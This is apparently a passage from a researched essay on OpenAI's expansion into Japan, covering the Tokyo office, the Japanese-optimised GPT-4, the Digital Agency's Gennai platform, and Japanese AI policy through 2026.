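On 1 April 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Japanese optimized GPT-4 Turbo*, citing Nikkei Asia, reported that the office would open that month. OpenAI confirmed this and held a press conference in Tokyo on 15 April. Although the company was "looking at" Japan in April 2023, it had opened offices in London and Dublin first.

OpenAI gave reasons for choosing Tokyo that could apply to many cities: it was a world leader in technology, had a culture of service and welcomed innovation. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was more specific at the press conference. He called Japan a crucial market and praised its positive attitude to AI, citing the LDP's AI White Paper and the Hiroshima AI Process, according to Dentsu-ho's *OpenAI Opens First Asian Office in Tokyo* (2024). Altman sent a video message.

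The LDP had been just as complimentary. Its new White Paper, dated four days before the press conference, named Altman first among more than 80 experts the team had consulted over the year.

Lightcap's remarks show that OpenAI wanted to connect the office with Japanese policy. They are weaker evidence that policy decided the location, because a company opening an office has reason to praise its hosts, and OpenAI already had customers in Japan to support. The manufacturer Daikin, the internet company Rakuten and Toyota Connected were using the business version of ChatGPT. The city of Yokosuka had given almost all its employees access, and OpenAI said 80% of them reported being more productive.

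OpenAI appointed Tadao Nagasaki as president of OpenAI Japan, to lead its commercial work and build a team for global affairs, sales, communications, operations and "other functions". The list did not mention research, though "other functions" could include it, and OpenAI promised to work with Japanese research institutions. Nagasaki said he would start by learning what different industries needed. The office was much closer to a sales and policy office than to the research and development base in Asahi's headline of April 2023, so it did less to help Japan learn to build large models itself, as the LDP had hoped.

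In February 2025 OpenAI and SoftBank announced a joint venture to sell AI to large Japanese companies, the same day Altman and Son met Prime Minister Ishiba.

### The Japanese version of GPT-4

Along with the office, OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-4 customised for Japanese, which it offered first to local businesses. The company said the model was better than GPT-4 Turbo, the standard model at the time, at translating and summarising Japanese text, and that it cost less and ran up to three times as fast.

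OpenAI's example was Speak, an app for learning English. The app could now explain users' mistakes in Japanese 2.8 times as fast, and its token costs fell by 47%. The number of tokens also fell, a detail included only in the Japanese text of the announcement. OpenAI had apparently found a way to split Japanese into fewer tokens, the one improvement that more data from the LDP could not have provided.

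If the price per token stayed the same, a 47% saving means that the new model used 53 tokens for every 100 the old one used. Japanese had needed about twice as many tokens as English in 2023, so this would have removed most of the extra cost. The drop in tokens alone would make replies about 1.9 times as fast, so to reach 2.8 the model must also have produced each token about 1.5 times as fast. These estimates assume that the replies stayed the same length, since shorter ones would also save tokens.

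The gains in speed and cost were large, but there was less evidence that the answers had improved. OpenAI gave no accuracy scores in its announcement, and Speak was a single customer that OpenAI had picked. The company also made no claim about Japanese culture, which Altman had mentioned alongside the language in April 2023.

OpenAI planned to release the model broadly to developers "in the coming months". It is unclear whether it did, but this mattered less once OpenAI released GPT-4o, a general model for all languages, a month after the Tokyo launch. Japan's Digital Agency (2025) gave examples of the models that ministries could use through the government's shared cloud system, and its example for Microsoft's service was the ordinary GPT-4o.

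GPT-4o scored almost as well in Japanese as in English on the culture-neutral questions in JMMMU, a 2024 test with images. But such a test is a poor guide to how well a model handles a Japanese ministry's paperwork. The Digital Agency therefore plans to run its own tests of Japanese ability, knowledge of law and policy, reasoning, handling of long documents and the tendency to make things up, according to its September 2026 slides.

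The agency is also trying to improve AI models' answers about Japan. In 2023, the LDP proposed that developers train their models on more Japanese data. The agency is instead collecting more than 18 million pages of documents, including the official gazette back to 1947, which a model can search when it answers a question. This works with any company's model and doesn't depend on persuading OpenAI to change its training.

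### Why the user figures do not show a trend

Lightcap said in April 2024 that more than two million people in Japan used OpenAI's services every week. A year earlier, Altman had spoken of more than a million daily users. The two figures can't be compared directly, because one counts weekly users and the other daily users.

A weekly figure includes everyone who used a program at least once in seven days, while a daily figure includes only those who used it that day. Two million weekly users could mean anything from about 286,000 users on an average day, if each person came once a week, to two million, if everyone came every day. Altman's figure of one million daily users falls well inside that range, so daily use may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

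Lightcap also referred to OpenAI's services as a whole, while Altman was talking about ChatGPT.

### Gennai and OpenAI's part in it

The Japanese government's use of AI grew far beyond the small trials of 2023. By September 2023 ministries were already revising their joint rules on using ChatGPT at work, according to the agenda in the Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), though the government did not publish the paper on the changes. In May 2025 the Digital Agency began testing Gennai, a platform built by its own staff. It gives officials AI apps for tasks such as translation, summarising documents and searching past answers in parliament. At least 1,200 agency employees took part in the first year.

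On 2 October 2025, Japan's Digital Agency and OpenAI announced that they would work together. Jiji Press' *Japan Digital Agency to Cooperate with OpenAI* (2025) reported that the agency would give its employees an OpenAI tool and was considering working with the company to develop an app for administrative work. Other government bodies could start using such services from the 2026 fiscal year. OpenAI (2025) went further, describing Gennai itself as "a new AI tool powered by OpenAI's advanced AI technology".

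The agency's documents do not support this. Gennai was already five months old. In November 2025 its chat app offered one model from Amazon and two from Anthropic, an American rival of OpenAI. On 29 May 2026 it offered four models, all from the same two companies, according to the agency's slides from that month. The September 2026 slides still show no OpenAI model, but their list dates from March, and the agency said it would add other models.

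OpenAI may have had a larger role than these lists show. The agency does not name the model behind many of Gennai's other apps, and OpenAI's models were available on the government's cloud through Microsoft and Oracle. But having access to Gennai does not mean that someone used an OpenAI model.

In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered the government to give more than 100,000 officials access to Gennai from May 2026. About 100,000 had it by 29 May, and the defence, education, health and industry ministries were still to be added. By November it was available to about 180,000, according to *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* (2026), a Jiji Press story.

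In a Digital Agency survey in August and September 2026, officials estimated that Gennai saved them an average of 110 minutes a week. More than half reported saving at least an hour, while 34.6% said their hours had stayed about the same, as Jiji Press reported in *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff* (2026). The survey received 6,439 valid responses, equivalent to less than 4% of the officials with access. The true average could well be lower, because people who like a tool are probably more willing to fill in a survey about it, and few respondents will have timed their work before and after.

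The government also began work on the first task on the LDP's 2023 list, drafting ministers' answers to parliamentary questions. In autumn 2026 the Digital Agency started a trial of an app that analyses a lawmaker's question and drafts several answers within minutes, using past government answers and parliamentary records. Nakatani had read out a similar answer from ChatGPT in 2023, as a joke at Kishida's expense. Officials using the app can choose a "policy explanation" style or a "political judgment" style. The agency hopes to put it into full operation in the 2027 ordinary session.

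### How far the government met Matsuno's conditions

Matsuno's conditions concerned privacy and cybersecurity. In 2023 the ministries addressed them by keeping confidential information out of chatbots, which was safe but meant that officials could not use chatbots for much of their work.

Gennai's designers tried to make the system safe enough for some of that information. Officials may enter material up to the middle of the government's three levels of confidentiality, subject to their ministry's rules. The contracts forbid training on officials' questions or the models' answers. The models run on the government's cloud inside Japan, and the data stays there.

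On paper, these measures meet most of Matsuno's conditions. The main weakness is that the description comes from the agency that runs Gennai.

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would seek certification under ISMAP, the government's security assessment for cloud services. It also lets eligible business customers store their data in Japan. Storage alone would not meet Gennai's standard, because where a model processes the data is a separate option.

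Kono's objection in 2023, that ChatGPT produced falsehoods, has proved harder to resolve. A government guideline of June 2026, excerpted in the Cabinet Secretariat's *関連政府文書、提言文書等*, still warns of wrong answers to the public, text that ignores Japan's language, culture and history, and decisions whose reasons nobody can trace. To address these risks, the Digital Agency requires officials to check what the models produce. This is sensible, but busy officials may not check fluent drafts carefully.

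The guideline also lists dependence on a single model and on a single supplier as risks. The government has since made reducing this dependence a central aim of Gennai. Its AI plan of July 2026 presents the platform as an example of "AI sovereignty", meaning the ability to choose and run models without relying too heavily on one company. The Digital Agency has signed contracts to try models from the Japanese companies NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks. It planned to invite bids in November 2026 for Japanese models to use from the 2027 fiscal year.

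This is a compromise between the two sides of the 2023 argument over a Japanese ChatGPT. The state is promising Japanese developers a customer rather than paying for one giant model. The agency says it will choose models on performance, whatever their origin. If the Japanese models do badly in the tests, that may be hard to combine with its aim of supporting domestic industry.

### OpenAI's later policy work

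OpenAI has also become a regular participant in Japanese policy debates. It contributed to a G7 and OECD pilot for monitoring the Hiroshima AI Process. In October 2025 it published recommendations for the Japanese economy, summarised in OpenAI's *AI in Japan* (2025). The company called for wide access to AI, investment in data centres, chips and renewable energy, and more education and retraining. It also praised Japan's "flexible intellectual-property framework". Nearly all of these measures would benefit OpenAI, though many might also help Japan.

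On 29 May 2026 the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who told her that certain Japanese financial institutions would get GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted model, to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. OpenAI was coordinating this with the American government. Katayama welcomed the news, saying that Japan had not had access to frontier AI until then, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026).

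Critics of foreign models had warned about this kind of dependence in 2023. Japan had an OpenAI office and banks that were OpenAI customers, but Americans still decided who could use the most powerful systems and when. Katayama was also waiting for access to Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. The American treasury secretary had promised access within two weeks, but Katayama told reporters that two weeks sometimes turns into four.
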